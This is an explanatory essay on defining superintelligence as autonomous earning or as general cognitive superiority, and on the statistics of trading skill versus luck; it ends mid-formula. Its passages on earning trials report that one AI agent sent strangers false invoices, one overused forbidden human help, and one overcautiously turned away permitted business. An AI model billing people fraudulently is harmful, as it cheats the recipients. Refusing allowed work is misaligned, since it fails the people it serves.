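# Defining superintelligence: autonomous earning or general cognitive superiority

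## The two definitions and what a definition has to do

Superintelligence is the usual name for artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability, but researchers and companies disagree about where the line falls. Under the older, cognitive definition, a system is superintelligent if it is far better than humans at practically every cognitive task. This definition goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the 1990s. Under the newer, earning definition, a system is superintelligent if it can earn a stated sum in a market with little or no human help.

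Two hypothetical programs show how the definitions differ. One starts with $100,000 in a brokerage account, trades on its own and ends the year with $1 million, but it cannot prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The other proves theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but it has never held any money. The trader meets an earning definition set at $1 million but fails the cognitive one, since mathematics is a cognitive task and a first-year student can learn that proof. The prover has earned nothing, but nobody has given it an account, so nobody knows whether it could. It has not met the cognitive definition either, because proofs are only one field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, for the same reason. The prover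 is close to reality, as the same report mentions an AI-built proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force.

Most writers place artificial general intelligence (AGI) between ordinary AI and superintelligence. AGI is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. A single system could, for example, draft a lease and learn an unfamiliar card game, each about as well as an ordinary person. Mark Gubrud coined the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, arrived at it independently in the early 2000s (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). Public discussion often fails to distinguish AGI from superintelligence, which matters here because nearly all the earning criteria were written for AGI or for something short of it.

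### An outcome or a capacity

Money in an account is an outcome that an accountant can confirm. Being better than humans at nearly everything is a capacity, which a system can have without using it and which sometimes doesn't show in its results. Yudkowsky's Alignment Forum wiki entry *Superintelligent* uses the example of tic-tac-toe. Two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence cannot beat a careful human, and Yudkowsky therefore requires only optimal play where nobody could do better. An outcome can also occur without the capacity. If ten thousand programs bet at random, a few will end the year with large profits.

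Defining a term by an outcome is attractive because it gives an operational definition, one that states a procedure for checking whether the term applies. For example, "feverish" can be defined operationally as "above 38°C on this thermometer". Chojecki (2025) presents this as a strength of the AGI definition proposed in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, calling it "operational and results-driven rather than based on cognition".

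An operational test, one with a procedure that anyone can follow, may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and the best-known failure in AI is the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge reading a text conversation could not tell it from a person, but this test measured the ability to fool a judge. Eliza, a chatbot from the mid-1960s, used replies such as "Tell me more" to hide its weak grasp of language, and Kahn notes that it still convinced some people that it understood them. Another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, passed the test in a live competition in 2014 despite having hardly any other human cognitive skills.

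A million dollars of profit raises the same worry, since it might reflect intelligence, a rising market or a large starting stake. Suleyman (2023), another co-founder of DeepMind, avoids the difficulty in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* by not claiming that the profit shows intelligence. He writes that "we don't want to know whether the machine is intelligent as such" and asks instead what it can get done. Anyone who uses the sum as a sign of superintelligence is making that claim and has to defend it.

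### A fixed sum or a comparison with humans

The million-dollar threshold is the same for a program, a shopkeeper and a hedge fund, and many humans have reached it. Reaching it therefore does not show that a system is more capable than humans, let alone far more capable. Inflation also lowers the threshold's real value a little every year.

The cognitive definition has no content until someone specifies the comparison class, meaning the humans the system is measured against. A chess program that loses to every grandmaster can still be superhuman compared with a typical adult. Definitions of AGI already use different comparison classes. One framework that Kahn describes, from Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others, uses a well-educated adult, while another, from Google DeepMind, uses a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Genewein and colleagues set a much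 higher bar for superintelligence, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

They also restrict those experts to the technology of 2010. Better tools make humans more capable, so the human standard changes as technology improves. In the extreme case, humans could pass any test by building a superintelligence and handing it the task. If a definition leaves out the date and the tools, two honest judges can reach different verdicts on the same machine.

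### Autonomy required or left out

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. For example, an agent told to arrange a trip searches for flights, compares them, pays and puts the dates in a calendar. Autonomy is how much of this it does without human decisions, corrections or help. The earning definition must require autonomy, because otherwise the profits a good human trader made while using a chatbot would count as the chatbot's.

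An earning definition has to specify which systems count as autonomous. *SoK* (2026), a study of the security of AI agents that handle money, sets conditions for an autonomous financial agent: it runs on a large language model, holds funds or payment credentials, plans and carries out its own transactions, deals with outside systems such as exchanges, and needs no human approval for each transaction. These conditions exclude "co-pilots" that wait for a person to confirm a trade, chatbots that give advice but cannot buy anything, and conventional trading bots that follow fixed rules. A conventional bot can run unattended for months and may well make a million, but its programmers did the thinking beforehand. Without some exclusion of this kind, an earning definition would count fairly old software as superintelligent.

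Autonomy also comes in degrees, which Chojecki turns into a number. For each task *t* in a set *B*, one counts the actions *a*(*t*) that the agent takes without interruption, divides by a cap *H*, and averages:

$$\widehat{A} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} \min\left(\frac{a(t)}{H},\, 1\right)$$

With a cap of 100, an agent that takes 40 actions before a human steps in scores 0.4 on that task, and an agent that takes 300 scores 1. The cap keeps one very long run from hiding many short ones. The formula counts a human fixing a typo the same as a human choosing the strategy, so a judge would still want to read the logs.

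Bostrom's 1997 wording of the cognitive definition, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala quote in *Superintelligence*, another Alignment Forum entry, mentions neither money nor independence. A machine that did nothing until asked a question, and then answered better than any living expert, could satisfy it. Some later authors include autonomy in their definitions. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. It observes that current systems tend to lack at least one of these, and may be very capable but narrow, or general but in need of constant oversight.

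### What a definition of intelligence should do

A 2008 exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky anticipated much of the present dispute. Hanson had suggested describing intelligence as economists describe a factory, with a production function that gives a system's output on a task from its inputs and features. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that a good definition should treat intelligence as a quantity rather than a yes or no, apply beyond humans, allow comparison between systems with different goals, and give credit for creative shortcuts. Ideally, it should also let us measure intelligence with a practical test.

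Yudkowsky concluded that the last wish conflicts with the two before it, so he dropped it. To measure anything, a tester must fix a task and its rules, such as a game of chess. A score based on legal moves then misses creative solutions outside the game, such as lifting the opponent's queen off the board. Fixing the task also fixes the goal, so a system that has a different goal scores badly because it isn't pursuing the one being tested.

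Making money is a better test than chess in this respect, because there are endless ways to do it and the tester need not list them. But the tester still gives every system the same goal and has to forbid some ways of reaching it. When Suleyman restated the $1 million challenge in January 2026, he included the word "legally", according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026). Few would want that word removed, but it means the result measures only what a system can do within the law.

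Yudkowsky also objected to economic measures because they depend on market prices. Prices let an economist add up different kinds of things, but he argued that relying on them "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", and that a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid valuations. Profit depends on what other people are willing to pay, so a system that judged a company's worth more accurately than the market could lose money for as long as the market stayed wrong.

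The cognitive definition does not fully meet the requirements on the list either. Yudkowsky imagines the Wright brothers designing an aeroplane using a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. A definition that measures machines against humans has the same defect, because it can mark the point at which a machine passes us but is a poor scale for anything beyond it.

### Who has proposed an earning criterion, and for what

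| Year | Proposal | Economic criterion | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as reported in 2024 | Could generate at least $100 billion in profits | AGI |
| 2023 | Suleyman | Turns $100,000 into $1 million | Artificial capable intelligence |
| 2025 | Chojecki | Work done per dollar, with five other conditions | Superintelligence |
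| 2026 | Lex Fridman's question to Jensen Huang | Starts a technology business and grows it to a value of $1 billion | AGI |

The best-documented proposal is Suleyman's test for "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the AI of 2023 and AGI or superintelligence. The test allows a human to approve various points and sign the documents. The 2026 restatement still treats the test as a milestone on the way to AGI, so the million dollars is not Suleyman's threshold for superintelligence.

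The OpenAI charter is a borderline case. Kahn treats it as the moment when financial metrics entered the definition of AGI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveys the definitions and separates those based on capabilities from those based on economic effects, giving the $100 billion figure as its example of an economic effect. The charter's definition belongs in the capabilities group. It uses economic value to choose the tasks, but the test is how a system compares with humans, which it could pass without selling anything.

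Fridman, a podcaster, asked Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, whether AI could build a billion-dollar business within five to twenty years. Huang answered that it already could, then added that Fridman had not said the company must last. Later, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. The criterion also depends on what investors think a company is worth, which may have little to do with what it has earned.

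Chojecki comes closest to an economic criterion for superintelligence itself. A system must pass six gates on the same set of tests. Among other things, it must beat teams of human experts across the families of tasks, keep improving itself without a marked slowdown, and reach "economic dominance". The economic gate is based on tasks per dollar, calculated as the number of tasks completed per hour at the required quality divided by the cost per hour. The system must reach 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the performance of a strong existing system and 1 is that of a reference target, such as a team of experts. If the existing system completes 2 tasks per dollar and the target is 12, the candidate must complete 11.

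This is very different from earning a sum in a market, because the candidate never has to find a customer. The economic gate also has a different logical role. A condition is necessary if nothing qualifies without meeting it, and sufficient if anything that meets it qualifies. In Chojecki's scheme, economic dominance is necessary, but only the six gates together are sufficient. The earning definition makes the much stronger claim that earning the money is sufficient by itself.

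Other candidates fall further short. *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services and concludes that markets are already superintelligent, since they produce more than unorganised humans do. This criterion is economic, but it sets no sum and does not require an AI agent to meet it. *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes*, by Nikulina, reports that Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, has suggested that superhuman AI would make its profits most easily in financial markets. This is a prediction about what such a system would do, not a test for identifying one. No known author sets a financial-market sum as the threshold for superintelligence itself, though one may exist.

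### What people want a definition for

Suleyman meant the $1 million test as a warning that AI had entered a new phase. A warning fails if the danger arrives first, so a useful criterion is one that every dangerous system would have to meet. The cognitive definition does badly by this standard. Alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and Yudkowsky expects many or most of its problems to appear before full superintelligence, which is "usually sufficient" for them to arise but rarely necessary. A system may meet an earning threshold sooner, but it could also become able to overpower people without ever earning money.

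Forecasters want a question that a stranger can settle on a given date. *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, a question on a prediction market, allows a starting stake of at most $100 and excludes gambling. Bank records and activity logs would mostly settle it. *Will we get ASI before 2031?* depends on whether an AI surpasses human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and whoever resolves it will have to use judgement.

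The parties to a contract have opposed interests in whether a definition has been met, so relying on judgement can lead to disputes. Microsoft's 2019 agreement gave it preferred commercial rights to OpenAI's models up to, but not including, AGI, and according to Kahn, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had been reached. The later agreement reportedly contained the profit figure.

A legal limit has to take effect earlier than any of these. *Keep the Future Human* argues for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence, and a law doing this must apply to a system before its developer releases it. Profits come after release, so a regulator would have to estimate the system's capacity to earn them from tests during development.

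## Setting the terms of an earning test

An earning test applies the earning definition by giving an agent some money, a target, a deadline and a set of rules. Most discussion of these tests starts from the one Suleyman proposed in July 2023, in which the agent would get $100,000 to invest and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months".

Suleyman gave two main reasons. First, chatbots had almost passed the Turing test, but this had taught people little about what AI could achieve or how it would affect society. Second, much of business requires only a computer, so an agent that could build an online shop could probably do many other things companies do, including hiring and lobbying.

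The agent would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and logistics firms, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) quotes a Bloomberg report in which the agent draws up blueprints, finds a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba and sells the item on Amazon or Walmart.com. Suleyman thought an agent might manage all this within two years, but named reliable memory and hierarchical planning as technical obstacles. Hierarchical planning means breaking a large goal into smaller ones and completing them all.

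Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes the January 2026 restatement: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" This version has no deadline and no retail platform. Read literally, it would let an agent buy shares and wait.

### Profit, revenue or final balance

"Make $1 million" is ambiguous, and reporters interpret it differently. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* calls the million a profit. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* describes turning $100,000 into $1 million, so the million is the final balance. In Gizmodo's version, the AI makes $1 million "on its initial investment", which could mean either. Suleyman later spoke of a "10X return on investment", according to *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* in the newsletter Metatrends. This is also ambiguous, because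 "return" can mean the gain alone or everything the investor gets back.

If the million is a final balance, the agent must gain $900,000 on its $100,000 stake. If it is profit, the agent must finish with $1.1 million. The 2023 wording could also mean revenue, but that would make the test nearly useless. An agent that repeatedly spent all its money on phones at $500 each and resold them at $490 would pass $1 million in sales after twelve rounds, with about $78,000 left.

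The Manifold Markets forecasting question *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* is decided by net income, or revenue minus costs. A tester using this measure still has to decide what unsold stock is worth on the last day, and should wait for the refund period to end before calculating the total.

### The deadline

If a stake *C* has to grow to a target *T* in *t* years, the money must multiply each year by

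$$m = \left(\frac{T}{C}\right)^{1/t}$$

For Suleyman's sums, read as a final balance, *T*/*C* is 10. The required growth then depends only on the time allowed.

| Time allowed | Growth needed each month | Equivalent multiple per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 115% | 10,000 |
| 6 months | 47% | 100 |
| 12 months | 21% | 10 |
| 5 years | 3.9% | 1.58 |
| 34 years | 0.6% | 1.07 |

The last row is an index fund, which holds a whole market's shares and requires no judgement from its owner. At 7% a year, it grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln 1.07 years, or about 34. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) makes the same objection with a spreadsheet script that picks mutual funds, which could also pass given enough time. The test's difficulty therefore depends largely on the deadline, and "a few months" is too vague. Growing tenfold in three months is equivalent to growing 10,000-fold in a year,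 compared with 100-fold if the deadline is six months. The Manifold question allows twelve months, which is easier than either.

A retailer would measure the required growth per stock cycle. This makes the task look less strange than a yearly multiple does, since nobody expects a shop to keep growing at that yearly rate. If it takes two months to have a product made, ship it and sell it, six months allows three cycles, and each dollar spent on stock, shipping, advertising and fees has to bring back about $2.15. If a cycle takes one month, $1.47 is enough. An agent might therefore do better with a modest product that it can reorder quickly than with a very profitable one that spends six weeks on a ship. Taking customers' payments before paying the manufacturer would help even more.

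Very short deadlines rule out businesses that manufacture new products. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial that gave agents 72 hours, and the businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' contest for real-world profit, ran for 77 hours. An agent can sell documents or website repairs in three days, but it can hardly design a product and get a factory to make it.

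### The stake and the target

An earning target has to set both a minimum multiple of the starting money and a minimum profit. With only a tenfold multiple, an agent could pass by turning $300 into $3,000 through a few freelance jobs, and with only a million-dollar profit, it could pass by leaving $100 million in a savings account. Suleyman's figures are demanding because the agent must find enough customers to make a large sum while starting from a fairly small one.

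The trials so far have used much smaller stakes. Bottleneck Labs gave each agent $300. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave each business $1,000. Small stakes limit the damage, but they leave little to spend on advertising or a second attempt after the first product fails.

The tester must also choose between a pass mark and a ranking. Andon Labs ranked models by average profit, and since every business lost money, the model that did least came first. That model would have failed a test with a pass mark of $1 million. But pass marks encourage recklessness, because an agent can get a one-in-ten chance of passing by staking everything on a fair bet.

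### Retail or trading

Language Log at first found the proposal puzzling because people usually credit a trading program's profits to its designer. But the proposal includes retail steps, which make it a different test from trading.

An online seller needs to judge what strangers will want and how much they will pay. It needs to negotiate, because cutting a manufacturer's price from $12 to $10 on an order of 20,000 units raises profit by $40,000. It also needs to plan over months, because a late shipment can waste an advertising campaign. A trader doesn't need suppliers or customers, but it has to predict prices better than other investors do and decide how much to risk on each prediction. A tenfold return in six months is so far above ordinary market returns that a trader would probably need borrowed money or options. These can multiply a stake or wipe it out in days, so luck would account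 for more of the result.

Retail profits don't measure judgement reliably. A commenter on Language Log points out that nearly all novelty gifts fail, while a rare hit makes a fortune. But a retail agent leaves emails, designs and supplier quotes that let a judge see why it made each decision.

Simulated markets let a tester repeat the trial. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, and the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. This tests whether a model can stay coherent for a long time, but it cannot show whether real people would want a product the model invented.

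Metatrends argues that an agent has already shown that making $1 million is possible, though outside retail and ordinary trading. In 2024 the researcher Andy Ayrey released Truth Terminal, an AI agent that posted on X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. The agent then promoted a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on a joke and the attention it attracts, and the value of its wallet passed $1 million. This arguably meets the 2026 wording, with half the stake. It fails the 2023 wording, because Truth Terminal designed no product and sold nothing on a retail platform. The $1 million was also a valuation, and selling a large holding of such a coin tends to push its price down, so a careful tester would count only what the agent had converted into dollars.

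### Human help

Suleyman would let humans open the bank account, sign contracts and "approve various points", but the approvals leave a lot of room for humans to make major decisions. Suppose an agent proposes ten products and its owner rejects nine. The owner has given only ten one-word replies, but has made the most important decision in the business by choosing what it sells.

The Manifold question closes most of this gap. The AI may hire people, but it must make the final decisions itself. For instance, it can pay a designer as long as it decides whether the design is good enough to use. The system's owners may do only what the law reserves for humans.

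Testers also need to record the help they give. Faisal reports that Andon Labs' rules allowed no human help, but that one model asked for it 21 times and another completed tasks the other models had passed to a person. A log of each request and answer would let readers judge how much any help affected the results.

### Legal and ethical limits

Bottleneck Labs' prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." One agent sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. The researchers voided all the invoices. If a few recipients had paid, a test that measured only the bank balance would have counted the money as earnings.

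The word "legally" excludes fraud, but many countries permit some unsolicited commercial email, so an agent can annoy thousands of people without breaking the law. Andon Labs therefore banned cold outreach, meaning unrequested messages to possible customers, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. It also barred agents from selling anything that a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

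Rules like this lower the score of an honest but overcautious agent. Faisal reports that one model read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away business it could have accepted. To distinguish excessive caution from poor commercial ability, a tester has to read the agent's reasoning as well as its accounts. Live tests also put the public at risk, so Suleyman thought a pause would probably be necessary before anyone ran such a system for real.

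### Borrowed reputation and accounts

An online seller with ten thousand good reviews will outsell a new one that offers the same product at the same price. If the tester lends the agent an established account, some of the profit will come from the account's reputation. Publicity has a similar effect, since people may buy from a shop because an AI runs it. Andreessen's gift probably brought Truth Terminal attention that an unknown agent would not have had.

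Some testers give the AI an existing business to run. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a working iPhone app with 61 users. Gil (2026) reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that the startup Skyfall AI wants to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce company and let its AI run much of it. Taking over a business tests management, and most managers do take over an existing one. But a company that made $200,000 last year might make the same this year under almost anyone, so the test should count only the difference from a realistic forecast. A test that starts from nothing doesn't need that forecast.

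### Computing costs

In the seven-agent trial, Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 on running the models, or about $400 per agent, which was more than each agent's entire stake. The agents spent $360 on everything else. In the iPhone app trial, the researchers announced a loss of $447, although the agent's cash fell by only $99.50. Computing presumably accounts for most of the difference. Andon Labs left computing costs out of its results, so its published losses understate the real ones.

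A tester who wants to know what an agent is able to do can reasonably ignore these costs, just as chess ratings don't account for the cost of electricity. But a tester who wants to know whether agents could support themselves, or whether companies will use them in place of staff, has to deduct them. Otherwise a developer could spend $5 million on computing to earn $1 million and report a success. Making the agent pay for computing out of the $100,000 would be stricter still, because it would have to decide which problems were worth thinking about.

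### Economic yardsticks for labour and output

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures how much human labour AI could replace, which can be very different from what an agent earns. If AI did bookkeeping better than any accountant, competition might push the price down to little more than the cost of computing. The AI would then earn almost nothing, but all of that bookkeeping would count towards "most economically valuable work". Conversely, an agent that made $1 million from one kitchen gadget would have outperformed humans at only a tiny part of the economy's work.

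The charter also doesn't specify how to measure "most" work. Counting by wages gives a surgeon's hour more weight than a cleaner's, while counting by hours treats them equally. Work also loses market value as machines do it more cheaply, so a tester would have to fix the list of valuable work at a particular date.

OpenAI's recent statements have not made the definition more precise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not restate what AGI is. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, company president Greg Brockman suggested that people would look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the creation of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasts this with independent researchers' warnings that the model's record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts. Neither Brockman's remark nor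 the researchers' objection includes an estimate of how much valuable work the model does better than people.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' own AGI announcements as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in a 2025 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Satya Nadella*. He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year, and also mentioned 5% growth after inflation for rich countries.

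Patel put the world economy at roughly $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion in a year. That equals the gains of about 11 million agents, each turning $100,000 into $1 million. But even 11 million successes might not produce that growth, because a trader's profit is largely somebody else's loss. Agents could pass a trading version of the test while adding almost nothing to total output. The economy could also grow by 10% without any agent getting rich. Nadella expected the industries that use AI to benefit most, with technology companies gaining less. Such growth would be strong evidence that something important had happened, but not of which system was responsible.

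### Most people would fail

Hackaday objected that by Suleyman's measure "most of us aren't intelligent, either". Language Log agreed that many intelligent and capable people would do badly at inventing and selling a product, and added that many would decline to try. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't intelligent.

Suleyman's disclaimer about intelligence "as such" answers Hackaday's objection but only part of Language Log's, which also covers capability. Language Log observed that people in other fields could just as well define a capable AI as one that manages a lawsuit, runs and publishes a psychology experiment, or oversees a home renovation. An agent that can sell kitchen gadgets may be unable to do any of these. Suleyman claims that success in retail would carry over to most business. This is plausible, since retail combines so many tasks, but testers would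 have to check it by trying the other tasks.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the Language Log post, offered a better defence. He argued that the test shows whether a system will make a big difference in the world by itself, because anyone who can "reliably" turn $100,000 into $1 million will soon have great wealth and power. Four successes in a row, with the proceeds reinvested each time, would turn $100,000 into $1 billion in two years if each took six months. In practice, growth would slow well before that, because a shop runs out of customers and a large trader's own orders start to move prices against it. But the defence depends on repeated success, and Suleyman's test requires only one. Hackaday noted that people who have made $1 million often go on to start companies that fail, and asked how many times an AI would have to succeed.

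## Telling skill from luck in financial markets

Hackaday asked how many times an AI would have to succeed, and the answer depends on how often it could succeed by luck. Nobody can calculate that chance for an online shop, but simple probability theory gives a good estimate for trading. Steady profits would also be most impressive in trading, because a trader competes with everyone else who studies the same prices.

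### Why beating the market might show intelligence

The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices reflect all available information. If public accounts showed that a $50 share was really worth $60, people would buy it until the price reached $60. The hypothesis assumes this happens so quickly that nobody can reliably profit from public information. The economist Eugene Fama did the most to establish the idea, in a 1970 review. In *My Life in Finance*, he explains that prices need not move completely at random, because investors still earn something for waiting and bearing risk. Only returns beyond that should average zero.

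If market prices fully reflected all available information, no agent could show its intelligence by trading. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this cannot happen when information costs money. In their model, traders can pay to learn part of a risky asset's future return. Those who pay buy more when the news is good, which raises the price and reveals some of the news to everyone else. If the price revealed all of it, nobody would pay for research, but then the price would reveal nothing and research would become very profitable. The market settles in between, where the gains from being informed just cover the cost.

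The traders in this model are identical until some buy information, so higher trading profits don't imply greater intelligence. An agent that beats the market by $50,000 using a $50,000 data subscription has only recovered its costs.

Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency relative to an observer makes a stronger case for a trading test. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient relative to you, within a domain, if you cannot systematically predict its errors. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an amateur, who will never find a better move by studying the board. The main example outside games is the short-term price of a heavily traded asset. Such prices are sometimes badly wrong, but people cannot reliably predict the direction of the correction.

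An agent that beat these prices year after year would be finding predictable errors that thousands of well-paid professionals had missed. This is a much harder standard than outperforming a typical adult, or even a single expert, but it covers only one domain. As Arbital points out, nobody knows how to make an asset market design a nuclear plant, so an agent could price shares better than the market and still be unable to design such a plant.

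### Excess return depends on a model of risk

Before crediting an agent with beating the market, a tester must decide what return to expect for the risks it took. The capital asset pricing model, a standard way to do this, assumes that investors are paid only for the risk of moving with the market as a whole. Suppose safe bonds return 3%, the stock market averages 9%, and an agent's holdings rise and fall 1.5 times as much as the market. The model predicts a return of 3 + 1.5 × 6 = 12%. If the agent averages 15%, its excess return is 3 percentage points.

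Those 3 points might come from skill or from compensation for a risk the model leaves out. This is the joint hypothesis problem. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* explains that any test of market efficiency also tests a model of how the market sets prices. If the data contradict the two together, nobody can tell whether the market is inefficient or the model is wrong.

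Skill is hardest to distinguish from compensation for risk when an agent beats the market by a few percentage points over many years. This problem hardly matters for an agent that multiplies its money tenfold in six months. No sensible model predicts an average return of 47% a month as compensation for risk, so the main alternative to skill is luck.

### Reaching $1 million by luck

Suppose an agent starts with $100,000, makes only fair bets and stops when it has either $1 million or nothing. On average, fair bets neither make nor lose money. The optional stopping theorem extends this to any system of varying the stakes and choosing when to stop, provided the agent has limited funds and cannot see the future. If *p* is the probability of reaching the target, the average final balance must equal the starting balance:

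$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 + (1-p) \times 0 = 100{,}000$$

So *p* is 10%. An agent that sometimes stops before it either reaches the million or runs out of money has a lower chance. If the million must all be profit, the agent has to reach $1.1 million, and its chance falls to 9.1%.

Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares two ways of making even-money bets. A timid player always bets the same small amount. A bold player bets everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A bold player who starts with $100,000 and aims for $1 million can get there with four wins in a row, passing through $200,000, $400,000 and $800,000. In a fair game, both players have a 10% chance of reaching the target, but the bold player finishes after only two bets on average, usually by losing everything.

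Trading costs make most bets slightly unfair, and betting boldly then gives a much better chance of reaching a large target. On an American roulette wheel, red comes up 18 times in 38. By Siegrist's formulas, a player betting on red has an 8.2% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million with bold play, but about a 1 in 20,000 chance by betting $10,000 at a time. According to Chen et al., in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, the mathematicians Dubins and Savage proved that no other strategy beats bold play in a fair or unfavourable game of this kind.

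Repeated attempts make a lucky pass likely. If a company runs ten independent agents, each with a 10% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. With 50 agents, it is over 99%. But a single agent named in advance has only a 1% chance of passing twice in a row and a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing four times in a row. Easwaran's word "reliably" matters because it requires this kind of repeated success.

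### How long a record has to be

An agent's final balance leaves out most of the evidence about whether it was skilled or lucky. Two agents might both gain 12% in a year, one through small gains in most weeks and the other through a single lucky trade. The Sharpe ratio distinguishes them by dividing the average return above the safe rate by the standard deviation of those returns, which measures how much they vary. An agent that beats the safe rate by an average of 12 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 12 points, has a ratio of 1. If the standard deviation were 6 points, the ratio would be 2.

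Random variation averages out over time, so a long record is better evidence than a short one with the same ratio. Statisticians measure this evidence with a *t*-statistic, which is the average return divided by the uncertainty in that average. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, show how it relates to the Sharpe ratio. With an annual ratio, the relation is approximately

$$t \approx \text{Sharpe ratio} \times \sqrt{\text{years}}$$

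By convention, a *t* of 2 is the minimum for taking a result seriously, because luck alone produces a value that far from zero only about 5% of the time. An agent with a ratio of 2 needs one year to reach it, one with a ratio of 1 needs about four years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. A contest lasting a few weeks therefore cannot separate skill from luck unless the skill is extraordinary.

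Even these figures are optimistic, because an agent whose true ratio is 1 will have a *t* of 2 after four years only on average, and will fall short about half the time. The trial would have to last about eight years to give it a four-in-five chance of passing.

A *t* of 2 also doesn't mean that the agent is 95% likely to be skilled. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list this misreading among five common errors in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*. Imagine 1,000 trading agents, of which ten have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest have no skill. After four years, about five of the skilled agents and 23 of the unskilled ones reach a *t* of 2, so fewer than one in five of the agents that pass are skilled.

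The simple formula assumes that returns are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. Real markets have calm and volatile periods, and they have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version that allows for both.

### Counting every attempt

Publishing only the best of several records makes luck look like skill. Harvey and Liu calculate that someone with no skill who tries ten independent strategies has a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. They also consider a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years. If it was the only strategy tried, luck would produce a result this good less than once in a thousand times. If it was the best of 200, the probability rises to 15%, and the record is only as convincing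 as a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 from a single strategy.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrects for this by raising the standard as the number of trials grows. It begins by estimating the best ratio that *N* unskilled trials would produce:

$$SR_0 = s\left[(1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

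Here *s* is the standard deviation of the ratios across the trials, *γ* is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and *Z*<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. TraderMath's *How Many Trials Stand Behind a Result* puts the expected best result at about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 trials, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Over one year, the annual ratios of unskilled agents have a standard deviation of about 1. A laboratory that ran 100 of them could therefore expect the highest ratio to be about 2.5.

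The next step compares the observed ratio with this hurdle:

$$DSR = Z\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,SR+\frac{g_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

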